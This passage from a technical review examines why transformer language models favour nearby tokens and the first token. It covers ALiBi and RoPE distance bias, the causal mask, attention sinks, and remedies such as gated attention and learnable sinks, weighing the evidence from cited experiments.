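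In real text the content scores differ. If they all lie between *a* and *b*, the exponentiated score at distance *x* lies between $e^{a}e^{-mx}$ and $e^{b}e^{-mx}$, and the total that softmax divides by lies between $e^{a}$ and $e^{b}/(1-e^{-m})$. The weight therefore satisfies

$$(1-e^{-m})\,e^{a-b}\,e^{-mx} \;\le\; \alpha(x) \;\le\; e^{b-a}\,e^{-mx}.$$

Wu and colleagues prove a bound of this form for every layer, assuming that queries and keys have limited size. The decay is exponential, but content can still outweigh it. A token whose content score is 5 points higher than another's gets more attention even if it is up to 10 tokens farther away at the steepest slope, or up to 1,280 tokens farther away at the shallowest. Because the slope is fixed in advance, as *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) notes, training can't reduce the penalty and can only produce content scores large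 enough to outweigh it.

### ALiBi over many layers

Over many layers the preference for recent tokens competes with the drift towards the beginning. Under ALiBi, a path that makes several short hops pays the same total penalty as one long jump, since the distances add up to the same number. All paths from a token *x* places back therefore carry roughly the same factor $e^{-mx}$, and what differs between tokens is the number of paths. Counting layers from zero, Wu and colleagues find that the influence of a token *x* places back, after layer *t*, is proportional to

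$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx},$$

up to constant factors. Going back one more token multiplies the number of paths by $(t+x+1)/(x+1)$ and the penalty factor by $e^{-m}$. Close to the query the first effect is larger, so influence grows with distance. It peaks at about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m-1}$$

and falls beyond that. With *t* = 32, the peak is about 49 tokens back for a slope of 1/2 and about 8,200 tokens back for a slope of 1/256. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, a network with only the shallow slope would never reach its peak, and influence would rise all the way back to the first token.

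According to the theorem, more layers move the peak back towards the beginning of the prompt, and a steeper slope moves it towards the end. These directions are reliable, but the exact distances are much less certain because the constants in the one-layer bound multiply from layer to layer. If content scores vary by just 1 point, the upper and lower limits above differ by a factor of about 19 at a slope of 1/2, and by that factor again for every further layer, so the true peak could be almost anywhere.

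The theorem also assumes one head per layer and no residual connections. With residual connections, most content skips attention in most layers. If attention supplied a tenth of each new state, a typical path through 32 layers would use attention about three times. With an ALiBi slope of 1/2, the influence along such paths peaks about three tokens back, rather than 49. This may be why ALiBi models keep such a strong preference for nearby tokens despite their depth.

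Wu and colleagues tested the predicted position biases by training small attention-only networks with a classifier on top. Each input held eight items, each followed by its label, and then a query item that matched one of the eight. The network had to give the matching item's label. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any place. In testing, the researchers kept the item vectors the same and compared accuracy with the matching item in the first, middle or last place. Deeper networks did better when the match came earlier, whatever the position encoding. A distance penalty with a slope of 0.8 shifted accuracy towards later matches, and RoPE did the same to a smaller extent. These networks are very different from language models, but their training had no position bias that could explain the result.

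### How much RoPE penalises distance

RoPE has no explicit distance penalty. If a query and key point the same way before rotation, a pair of dimensions with rotation speed θ contributes $|q||k|\cos(x\theta)$ to the attention score at distance *x*. For small angles the cosine is about $1-(x\theta)^2/2$, so exponentiating the score gives a weight that falls with distance like a bell curve, as $e^{-c\,x^2\theta^2}$, where *c* grows with the lengths of the vectors.

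Wu and colleagues' lemma on RoPE gives a decay of this form. The lemma considers only the pair of dimensions that rotates most slowly. It assumes that the angle between query and key before rotation, plus all the rotation over the prompt, stays within half a turn. The slowest pair usually turns by about $\theta = 1/10{,}000$ of a radian per token, so this allows prompts of up to about 31,000 tokens. At a distance of $x = 1{,}000$ tokens, $x^2\theta^2$ is only 0.01, so this part of RoPE hardly penalises distance in short prompts.

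The lemma is also weaker than it looks, because even a head whose weights grew with distance would satisfy it. Within half a turn the bell curve never falls below a fixed minimum, and the lemma's free constants can absorb the remaining variation. The claim of decay depends on the cosine, which supports it only for queries and keys that are already aligned. The multi-layer version has the same weakness, and its peak is even farther away than ALiBi's. With *t* = 32 and *c* = 1, the peak is about 40,000 tokens back, beyond any prompt that the theorem covers.

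Pairs that rotate faster penalise distance much more. The standard speeds range from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At a distance of 100 tokens, the faster half of the pairs have rotated by anything from part of a turn to many turns, so their contributions largely cancel, while the slower half remain nearly aligned. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) derives from this spacing that the expected score falls roughly with the logarithm of the distance.

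The table shows the scores for a query and key that would score 10 at distance zero. Each 1-point drop in score divides the weight by about 2.7.

| Position encoding | 10 tokens back | 100 tokens back | 1,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi, slope 1/2 | 5 | −40 | −490 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/256 | 9.96 | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| RoPE, slowest pair only | 10 | 10 | 9.95 |
| RoPE, all pairs equally aligned | about 7 | about 4 | about 2 |

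In the last row, the weight falls more than a hundredfold between 10 and 1,000 tokens. Whether RoPE builds in a strong preference for nearby tokens therefore depends on which pairs a model uses and whether its queries and keys are aligned to begin with.

The small networks that Wu and colleagues trained must have used the faster pairs, because the networks' inputs were only 17 tokens long. The slowest pair turns by about 0.002 radians over that distance, far too little to shift accuracy. Wu and colleagues prove a version of the lemma for all pairs together, but at the standard speeds its conditions hold only for prompts of at most four tokens.

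### Which rotation speeds trained models use

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, dispute the common view that RoPE is useful because it makes attention decay with distance. The usual demonstration sets every entry of every query and key to one, and the scores then decay. When the researchers drew the entries at random, the average score was zero at every distance. This is also why RoPE makes little difference in an untrained network.

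They also prove that under RoPE, for any query and any chosen distance, some key has its largest attention weight at exactly that distance. A query and key that start out misaligned can become better aligned as the distance grows. *LLM Biases* (2026) similarly concludes from the general formula that RoPE can create a position bias, but that the bias need not favour either recent or early tokens.

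Barbero and colleagues measured the queries and keys of Gemma 7B on ten quotations from Shakespeare to find out which rotation speeds the trained model relies on. Each head has 128 rotating pairs of dimensions, and the lengths of a pair's query and key parts limit how much the pair can add to the attention score. In every layer, these lengths were on average much greater for the slowest pairs. The first and last layers also made some use of the fastest pairs. Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, had no such pattern, so the preference for slow pairs probably results from RoPE. The researchers report consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B.

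The third row of the table therefore describes most of Gemma's heads better than the fourth, and RoPE itself penalises distance only mildly in short prompts. However, vector length is only an upper limit on a pair's effect, and an average over 16 heads can hide a few that behave differently.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, argue the opposite. They define RoPE's distance bias as the score at a given distance, averaged over token content, and prove that it favours near tokens over very distant ones. One of the proof's assumptions is that the average score stays positively related to the sum of the pairs' cosines. This held for all 1,000 pairs of positions they checked in a trained 7-billion-parameter RoPE model, at distances of up to 64,000 tokens.

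That is useful evidence that queries and keys in trained models are not random, as in Barbero and colleagues' second test. But the theorem concerns extreme distances. With a slowest speed of 1/500,000, as in the model that Wang and colleagues trained, "near" means two or three tokens back and "very distant" means more than 500,000 tokens back. The theorem therefore has no consequence for any two tokens in an ordinary prompt.

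### Heads that attend by position

A few heads do use RoPE's fast pairs, and they produce the sharpest preference for nearby tokens. Barbero and colleagues explain that if every token has the same key, and every query is that key rotated back by one token's worth of the fastest rotation, then after RoPE rotates them both, the query lines up exactly with the key of the preceding token and with no other nearby key, whatever the words are. With long enough vectors, nearly all the attention goes to the preceding token. Gemma 7B has a head of this kind in its first layer, and one in its last layer that attends to its own token. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without a position encoding can't do this.

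In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) measure whether a head attends by position or by content. A head acts positionally on a prompt if its scores stay the same when the earlier tokens swap places, and symbolically if each score moves with its token. They prove that a head can do both only if it attends evenly to all earlier tokens.

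They then gave Gemma-2-2B a list of 256 people and their favourite colours and asked about one of them. They swapped entries in the list and scored how far each head's attention stayed in place (positional) or followed the entries (symbolic). Heads were more positional in early layers and more symbolic in later ones. Pairs with slow rotation behaved symbolically, while those with moderately fast rotation behaved positionally. The fastest pairs often scored high on both measures, which by the theorem means they spread attention nearly evenly. They ran the same analysis on two Llama-3.2 models and two Qwen2 models.

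A positional head can favour any place in the prompt, not only recent tokens. The scores also depend on the question. Symbolic behaviour dominated when the question concerned the first person on the list, but positional behaviour gradually took over as the question moved to later entries. A single head can combine both behaviours. The first head of layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B used its slowest pairs symbolically and a range of intermediate pairs positionally.

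### A U from the edges of the prompt

Urrutia and colleagues also prove a U-shaped result for a purely positional head. Its task is to return the token at a position named in the query, such as "the token at position 5". In their solution, all keys are identical and the query's angle encodes the requested position *j*, so position *i* gets a score of cos(θ(*j* − *i*)). The requested token always has the highest score, 1, and with *n* positions its weight is

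$$w(j)=\frac{e}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\cos(\theta(j-i))}}.$$

The numerator is the same for every *j*. The sum in the denominator is largest when *j* is in the middle, because nearby tokens contribute the most to it and a middle token has them on both sides instead of one. With eight positions and a rotation of 22.5 degrees per token, the requested token gets a weight of 0.24 at either end and 0.17 in the middle.

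The proof concerns the attention weight on the requested token. The researchers observed the U-shaped accuracy in small models with one layer, one head and one rotation speed, trained on sequences of 32 tokens and a query. When the rotation was too slow for the task, accuracy was lowest for positions in the middle. When the model instead had to find a token by its content, rotation that was too fast made accuracy highest in the middle.

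This U differs from the U-shaped attention that Hsieh and colleagues measured across documents. For any single query, the head's weights have one peak, at the requested position, and the head has no preference for the ends of the prompt. It does better at the ends because positions there have fewer neighbours to be confused with. This effect may contribute to lost in the middle when a task depends on finding something by its position, but most questions about documents ask for content, and the same small models produced the opposite shape when they searched by content.

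### The causal mask and layer normalisation

Models can favour nearby tokens without any position encoding. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Behind RoPE* for a network that also has no learned parameters or feed-forward steps. Each token starts as a vector of length 1, and the query, key and value are all the token's normalised state. If the tokens are unrelated, so that their vectors are at right angles on average, the first layer's scores don't depend on position, but the second layer's do.

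Their formulas give the following values for four unrelated tokens at the second layer, when token 4 is the query.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of state after layer one | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.60 | 1.51 |
| Score without normalisation | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.27 |
| Score with normalisation | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The first token's attention output is a copy of its own vector, so adding it to the old state doubles the length. Later tokens mix in vectors that point in other directions, so their states end up shorter. Without normalisation, these differences in length don't affect the scores of the three earlier tokens, which are all equal. Normalisation divides each state by its length, which lowers the scores of the longer, earlier states more. The scores then rise steadily towards the query.

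The pattern requires both the causal mask and normalisation, although Kim and colleagues attribute it to the mask. Without the mask, every token would mix in the same number of others, and all the states would have the same length. Without normalisation, the lengths would differ, but the scores of earlier tokens would be equal.

The mask therefore concentrates cumulative influence on the first token across layers. Within a layer, the mask and normalisation together tilt the attention weights slightly towards recent tokens.

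The tilt in this calculation is tiny. Token 4 gives tokens 1, 2 and 3 weights of 0.183, 0.186 and 0.188. In simulations with 50 tokens, the pattern was faint in the second layer and clearer by the third and fourth. It weakened under ordinary layer normalisation with the usual $\sqrt{d}$ scaling, which makes scores larger and sharpens the softmax.

To see whether the pattern survives training, Kim and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and no position encoding on 20 billion tokens of web text. They averaged its internal scores over the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents it had not trained on. In the second layer, scores rose steadily towards the query, as predicted. The rise was much stronger than in the simulation, which they attribute to the learned matrices. The feed-forward part of the first layer unexpectedly reversed the pattern before the next normalisation restored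 it, and they say they can't explain why. The test shows that a model with no other source of position information ends up with this preference, but not that models with RoPE depend on the same mechanism.

Kim and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B on texts of 1,024 tokens. RoPE's effect depends only on the distance between two tokens, so they subtracted the average attention score at each distance. Beyond the first layer, a pattern remained that depended on absolute position and was concentrated at the first few keys. It ranged over about ±1, compared with about ±10 for the scores themselves, but a difference of 1 in the score changes an attention weight by a factor of 2.7.

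This is weaker evidence than it seems. The subtraction removes the average preference for nearby tokens along with everything else that depends on distance, so the test can't measure how much the mask contributes to that preference. An attention sink at the first token would also leave a pattern at the first few keys.

### Evidence from trained models

The ALiBi explanation has been tested most directly. Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted influence in ALiBi models without using any content scores, and their predictions came close to the measured values. This result concerns cumulative influence, but it would be hard to explain if the distance penalty didn't favour recent tokens within layers.

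The closest thing to a direct test of RoPE's effect is a prompt made of one repeated word, where only the rotation can distinguish one earlier token from another. Llama-2's attention declines slowly on such prompts, much as it would if the decline came from the slowest-rotating pairs of dimensions. If all the pairs had been equally aligned, attention would have fallen steeply within the first hundred tokens. RoPE's built-in decay is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the steep rise near the query in ordinary text.

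The result doesn't count against the other explanations. Averaging over all heads could hide the effect of a few heads that attend to the preceding token. The mechanism that depends on the mask and normalisation also can't operate when the tokens are identical, because averages of identical vectors all have the same length.

GPT-2 provides the clearest evidence that training can create a preference for nearby tokens, because nothing in the design of its learned position vectors favours them. Kamoda and colleagues found two components in these vectors that affect the first layer's scores. One acts as a linear penalty on distance, much like ALiBi, and the other is wave-shaped, like RoPE. Together they raise the scores of nearby tokens, regardless of what those tokens are. The analysis uses only the weights, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of text, but it covers only the first layer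 of one small, old model.

Learning probably also causes most of the steep rise in RoPE models, since Gemma 7B's fast-rotating pairs have an effect only in the few heads that learned to use them. But none of these studies changed the position encoding of a large trained model and measured the effect on the attention weights of nearby tokens. The experiments that alter RoPE in trained models change it at the first token and measure the attention sink.

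## Training experiments on why the first token attracts attention

Researchers have studied the first token's large weight more than the preference for nearby tokens, by training many models with one part changed and measuring the sink each time. Most of these experiments test an explanation based on softmax. Each query's weights must add up to 1, so a head must assign attention even when no token has useful information for that query. Attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output.

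Suppose a prompt has ten tokens. The first has a value vector of length 0.2, and the other nine have value vectors of length 10, all at right angles to one another. If a head spreads its attention evenly, its output has length 3.0, and the residual connection adds that output to the token's state whether or not it is useful. If the head instead gives the first token a weight of 0.95 and splits the remaining 0.05 evenly among the others, the output has length 0.25. The weights add up to 1 either way, but putting most of the weight on the first token makes the output twelve times shorter.

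In this example, the first token's score has to exceed the others by 5.1 points to get a weight of 0.95. With 1,000 tokens, the gap has to be 9.9 points, because each of the 999 other tokens draws some weight. If the softmax account is right, a model that handles long texts needs a larger gap between its sink's score and the other scores.

Xiao and colleagues proposed this account in 2023, after they noticed the sink while trying to make long-running text generation more efficient. A model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with every token. Dropping the oldest entries keeps the cache small, but as soon as the first few tokens were dropped, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping just the first four tokens in the cache brought perplexity back down. This is good evidence that a trained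 model depends on its sink, but it doesn't explain why training produces one.

### Changing the optimiser, the data and the architecture

Gu and colleagues looked for the cause by training small models in the style of Llama 2 from scratch, changing one thing at a time. The default model had ten layers with eight heads each and about 60 million parameters, and it trained for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. They measured the sink rate on 100 sequences of 64 tokens without a start marker.

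| Model | First-token sink rate |
|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% |
| No weight decay | 15.2% |
| Weight decay five times the default | 41.1% |
| Weight decay fifty times the default | 0.01% |
| Random first token in every training text | 27.0% |
| Random second token | 21.0% |
| Random first and second tokens | 2.0% |
| No position encoding | 20.4% |
| ALiBi instead of RoPE | 20.8% |
| Learned position vectors instead of RoPE | 33.1% |
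| Normalisation after each step instead of before | 13.5% |

The default rate is far below the 92% and 99% that the same researchers measured in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The small models are therefore more useful for studying whether a sink forms than for estimating how strong it would be in a large model.

The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew. A smaller learning rate, which makes each update smaller, delayed the sink and left it weaker even when the researchers added training steps. Changing only the batch size had no effect. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, strengthened the sink up to a point. At fifty times the default weight decay there was no sink, but this is weak evidence because the model also performed much worse. Its validation loss (prediction error on new text) rose from 3.73 to 5.24.

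The sink formed with every position encoding tested, including ALiBi, which penalises attention to the first token more than to any other. It also formed with no position encoding.

The data experiments are the most revealing because they all used the same causal mask. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, the sink moved to the second token, with a sink rate of 14.1%. When Gu and colleagues put one fixed token in second or third place in every text, the sink always formed there. The first token usually has an advantage because it attends only to itself, so context can't change its state. But a model can learn to use another position if the training data make that position easier to rely on.

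### An empty slot in every head

If heads attend to the first token because they have attention to spare, giving them a better place to put it should remove the first-token sink. Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra learned key with a zero value vector, so attending to it added nothing to the output. This key received an average weight above 0.3 in 73% of heads, the first token's sink rate fell to zero, and the validation loss barely changed. When they added a learned value vector without a key, the first-token sink remained, with a sink rate of 17.5%.

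They then gave the slot a fixed value vector of various lengths, so that attending to it was no longer free.

| Length of the slot's value vector | Sink rate of the slot | Sink rate of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

Heads attended to the slot when it was harmless and to the first token when it wasn't, which is the most direct evidence for the softmax account. The slot attracted four times as many heads as the first token did in the default model, so the ordinary sink rate probably missed many heads with spare attention.

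If this account is right, sinks should also vanish when the weights don't have to add up to 1. The unnormalised sigmoid model described earlier fits this, with a sink rate of 0.44%. So does an unnormalised model with a different positive function, which had a sink rate of 0.8% and a slightly lower validation loss than the default. At 1 billion parameters, the softmax model had a sink rate of 45.1% and a validation loss of 3.07, compared with 2.5% and 3.10 for the unnormalised sigmoid model. Because unnormalised weights aren't shares, Gu and colleagues divided them by their total before computing these rates.

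### Positions with nothing to fetch

A head needs a sink only for queries that have no relevant information to retrieve, so a model with fewer such queries should have a weaker sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (September 2026) tests this on models with about a million parameters that had to find a value hidden in 96 tokens of filler. One version trained to predict every token as well as the answer, and the other trained to predict only the answer.

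Models trained to predict every token gave the first token 31.6% of their attention, averaged over heads, layers and three training runs, compared with 4.9% for models trained to predict only the answer. The two groups found the hidden value about equally often (32% and 33% of the time), so the extra attention to the first token didn't help with the task.

The result fits the softmax account, but the amount of training signal could also explain it. A loss at every position gives the network far more to learn from, and Gu and colleagues found that sinks need effective training on plenty of data. The equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, because both versions did only a little better than the 25% that a model would get by returning any value in the text. The runs also varied too much to draw conclusions from a single small model. The three models that predicted every token gave the first token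 46%, 9% and 41% of their attention.

### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

The softmax account explains how a head can do nothing, but not why so many heads in large models should do nothing most of the time. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, propose that it keeps tokens distinct. Too much mixing can lead to the rank collapse described earlier, and a sink lets each layer mix less. (Barbero also led the study of RoPE's rotation speeds in Gemma 7B.)

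Their theorem bounds how much a small change in one token's initial state can change another token's final state. The bound sums over all the paths between the two tokens, as attention rollout does, but includes every head. It can grow with the number of layers, heads and tokens. A sink lowers the bound by taking attention weight away from the paths between ordinary tokens.

In the four-token example with two layers, equal scores and a residual connection, token 2 had 0.19 of the influence on the last token. If each of tokens 2 to 4 instead gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and splits the rest evenly among itself and any other tokens it can attend to, token 2's influence falls to 0.02 and the first token's rises to 0.70. However, rollout ignores the length of value vectors, so if the first token's value vector is short, its actual influence would be much smaller.

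Barbero and colleagues tested whether the attention sink limits mixing between tokens in Gemma 7B. They replaced one word in a text, for example "greatest" with "best", and measured how far the change spread through the hidden states. It spread much further when they removed the start marker, and the attention maps became smoother. The results support the claim that the sink limits mixing, but they are weaker evidence that this is why the sink exists, since removing a token the model relies on may disturb the model in other ways.

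One of Gemma's first-layer heads fits both accounts. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. Of all the tokens in the text, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

If sinks prevent over-mixing, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues report that both predictions held, in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, 80% of heads had strong sinks.

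The evidence on whether attention sinks increase with model size is mixed. Gu and colleagues compared five families of models and found a clear increase only in Pythia, whose smallest model, with 14 million parameters, already has sinks. Their sink rates for Llama 2 were 92.5% with 7 billion parameters and 91.7% with 13 billion. Another study's 80% for the largest Llama 3.1 is lower than the 99% they measured for Llama-3-8B, but the two figures may not be comparable because sink rates fall as texts get longer.

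Whether a sink grows with text length can also depend on how it is measured. In the September 2026 study, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 12.6% when the test texts were lengthened from 96 to 768 tokens, but it rose from about 30 times an equal share to 97 times. The models were trained only on 96-token texts, so this result does not test the prediction about training length.

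### A switch for turning heads off

Gated attention gives heads another way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, leave softmax unchanged and multiply the output of the attention step by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta),$$

where *Y* is the head's output, *X* is the hidden state of the token doing the attending, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With a gate of 0.02, the output of length 3.0 in the ten-token example shrinks to 0.06, wherever the head puts its attention.

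"Gated Attention for Large Language Models" compared more than 30 variants of gated attention in models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The best kind of gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, averaged over layers, and from 83% to 4% in layer 21. It also improved the models, lowering average perplexity in the 15-billion-parameter model from 6.03 to 5.76, a bigger improvement than adding a similar number of parameters elsewhere.

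The attention weights in a gated model still add up to 1, so this constraint alone can't be enough to produce a sink. The constraint matters when a head has no other way to keep its output small. The gates also fit the over-mixing account, because a closed gate stops a head from mixing tokens, just as a sink does.

The September 2026 study reprints further results from Qiu and colleagues on different gate designs. A gate that all heads shared left 30.1% of the attention on the first token. A gate on the value vectors, which depends on the token supplying the information rather than the one receiving it, left 29.7%. A gate that ignored the input left 36.4%. The gate removed most of the sink only when it was separate for each head and responded to the query.

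A gate had to learn to close before it reduced the first token's share of attention. When the September 2026 study added a gate to its own small models, that share fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between runs. The gates were still mostly open after 1,500 training steps, averaging 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the model that Qiu and colleagues trained.

### Changing the softmax itself

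OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use a simpler remedy, a learnable sink. Each head has a learned number *c* that competes with the tokens for attention:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{e^{c}+\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}},$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the attention score. The weights on real tokens now add up to less than 1, and the remainder goes nowhere.

Lai and colleagues tried a learnable sink while developing MiniMax's sparse attention. In some heads it absorbed most of the spare attention, but in others the first token was still the main sink. Perplexity on agent tasks didn't consistently improve, so they left the learnable sink out of the final design. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Affine-Scaled Attention* for models with up to 3 billion parameters. A learnable sink reduced the first token's attention weight, but attention still concentrated on the sink and the first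 token.

Bae and colleagues point out that the added term doesn't depend on the input. Of the four gates from Qiu and colleagues described above, the one that ignored the input also left the most attention on the first token. The empty slot that Gu and colleagues tested had a key vector, so its score could vary with the query. That may be why it replaced the first token completely, although their models were also much smaller, which could also explain the difference.

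Affine-scaled attention makes the adjustment depend on the query. It replaces each softmax weight $w_j$ with

$$a\,w_j + \frac{\bar a - a}{N},$$

where *a* is a scale between 0 and 1 computed from the hidden state, $\bar a$ is its running average and *N* is the number of keys. The aim is to free the weights from adding up to 1. For a query that can attend to all *N* tokens, though, the adjusted weights always add up to $\bar a$, whatever *a* is. The scale mainly decides how much of the attention follows softmax and how much is spread evenly. If $\bar a$ is 0.6, *a* is 0.2 and *N* is 1,000, a first-token weight of 0.8 becomes about 0.16.

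With affine scaling, the first token's weight in the 1-billion-parameter model was lower than with either ordinary softmax or a learnable sink. Part of this drop is built into the formula, since a scale below 1 shrinks any large weight. The accuracy results are more independent evidence that affine scaling is useful. Averaged over six question-answering tests, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.8% with softmax, 61.6% with a learnable sink and 62.4% with affine scaling. All of these models learned partly by imitating larger ones, so models trained in the ordinary way might respond differently.

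| Change | First-token attention |
|---|---|
| Empty slot with its own key (Gu and colleagues) | sink rate from 18.2% to 0% |
| No normalisation, 1 billion parameters (Gu and colleagues) | sink rate from 45.1% to 2.5% |
| Gate for each head and query (Qiu and colleagues) | average share from 46.7% to 4.8% |
| Learnable sink (Lai and colleagues; Bae and colleagues) | lower, but still a sink in some heads |
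| Affine scaling (Bae and colleagues) | lower than with a learnable sink |

### The other end of the prompt

These experiments provide much less evidence about attention to the end of the prompt. Attention weights still sum to 1 after softmax in a gated model, so the 42 percentage points that the first token lost must have gone to other tokens. Qiu and colleagues don't report how that gain varied with distance from the query, but they note that the gate strengthened the final layer's existing tendency to attend to individual tokens. Removing the sink could therefore have raised the weight on recent text, on relevant text or on both.

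The September 2026 study measured how accurately its models found a hidden value at different depths, not their attention weights. The ungated model did 11 points better at 96 tokens when the value was in the first quarter than in the last, but 15 points better at 768 tokens when it was in the last quarter. The study concludes that the sink and the uneven accuracy are separate problems, partly because the gated model had the smaller sink but the steeper accuracy curve at 768 tokens. However, its table gives the gated model almost equal accuracy in the first and last quarters, 35.7% and 35.9%. With so few trials at each depth, neither the steeper curve nor the near-equal accuracy is reliable. Despite the title, the longest text tested was 768 tokens, and the tests at a million tokens are only planned.

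Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, changed the attention rule for a different reason, to reduce the repeated information that reaches a token through the tokens in between. For each query, they compare every earlier token with the one just before the query. The more similar the two are, the more they scale down the earlier token's weight. They then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.

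The query's own token and the one before it are never scaled down, so this rule tends to shift weight towards the end. In the four-token example with equal scores, halving the last token's weights on tokens 1 and 2 and renormalizing changes the row from 1/4 each to 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3.

Lee and Clark trained models with 450 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested whether they could recall a five-digit passkey from texts of 1,216 tokens. The standard model's accuracy formed a U-shaped curve across passkey positions, while the modified model did better at every position and had no U-shaped curve. This suggests that a change to attention can flatten accuracy without making the attention weights even. However, the test used ten trials per position, and its texts were longer than those in training, at a length where the standard model was already close to failing. Lee and Clark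 also report accuracy but not the attention weights on the first or last tokens.

### A first-token preference without softmax

If the softmax rule were the only cause of sinks, Mamba shouldn't have them, because it doesn't use softmax attention. It reads a text in order and updates a fixed-size running summary at every token. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) rewrites Mamba's output at each position as a weighted sum of the tokens so far, with coefficients that serve as attention weights. These coefficients can be negative and don't have to add up to 1, so Mamba can ignore the whole text without a sink.

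Falcon-Mamba-7B, a trained language model, nevertheless concentrates on the first token. Its coefficients are spread fairly evenly in the early layers, but the first token's share grows with depth and dominates in the last layers. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with a version of the sink rate that uses channels in place of heads, with the threshold of 0.3 and a sample of 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer.

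They also offer a theory for a simplified Mamba, where all token vectors have length 1 and every layer and channel uses the same parameters. In this model, the first token's direction never changes. Each later token turns towards that direction if its interaction with the first token is positive, and towards the opposite direction if it is negative. Under some further conditions on the parameters, all the tokens converge exponentially fast to a single line from almost every starting arrangement.

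This theorem concerns hidden states and can't explain the measured coefficients. Once all the tokens lie on one line, each earlier token matches the query equally strongly, so the coefficients differ only because of Mamba's decay with distance, which gives the first token the smallest one. The theorem resembles Wu and colleagues' result for the causal mask, in which every token's context collapses onto the first token without any large attention weight.

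The measurement is a bigger problem for the softmax account than the theorem is. It suggests that a trained network can favour the first token even when nothing forces its weights to add up to 1. However, it comes from a single model, and it leaves open whether the first token contributes as little in Mamba as it does in a transformer's sink. In transformers, removing the requirement that weights add up to 1 nearly eliminated the sink in every model that Gu and colleagues tested, so Falcon-Mamba's preference probably has a different cause.

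## Interventions on trained models at the first position

The first token of a prompt is often a special marker, it has the first position encoding, and the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. Since these properties usually occur together, attention maps can't show which makes the first token a sink. Researchers have separated them by changing one at a time in trained models, without further training.

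Kiya and colleagues ran the most complete set of these tests, on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B, all of which use RoPE. They measured sink rates on 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens each, using the usual threshold of 0.3.

### Moving the beginning-of-sequence token

Three of the five models place a beginning-of-sequence token before the text. Kiya and colleagues swapped it with the token in position 16.

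| Model | First position, normal order | First position, after the swap | Position 16, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 43.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.3% | 16.8% | 63.8% |

A sink formed wherever the marker was placed, but in the Llama models the first position also kept its own sink, no matter which ordinary word replaced the marker. In Mistral, the first position mostly lost its sink when the marker moved. In texts without the marker, only 3.4% of Mistral's heads had a first-token sink, compared with 73% to 93% in the other four models. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) similarly reports that models trained with the marker always visible can form a first-position sink without it, within their lowest layers.

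### Changing the position code and the attention pattern

For the remaining tests, Kiya and colleagues used texts without the marker. To test the position code, they rotated the first token's key as though the token stood at a random later position. To test self-only attention, they set token 16's attention weight on itself to 1 and its weights on all earlier tokens to 0, in every layer. They did not constrain how much later tokens attend to token 16, which is what the sink rate at position 16 measures.

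| Model | First token, unchanged | First token, key rotated for another position | Token 16, unchanged | Token 16, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% |

Changing the rotation barely affected the sink, except in Mistral, where the sink grew. This shows that a first-token sink doesn't need the first RoPE index. It is weaker evidence that rotation plays no part, because at the standard speeds the slower half of the rotating pairs turn by less than 0.7 radians over 64 tokens, so the change would barely affect a head that relies on those pairs.

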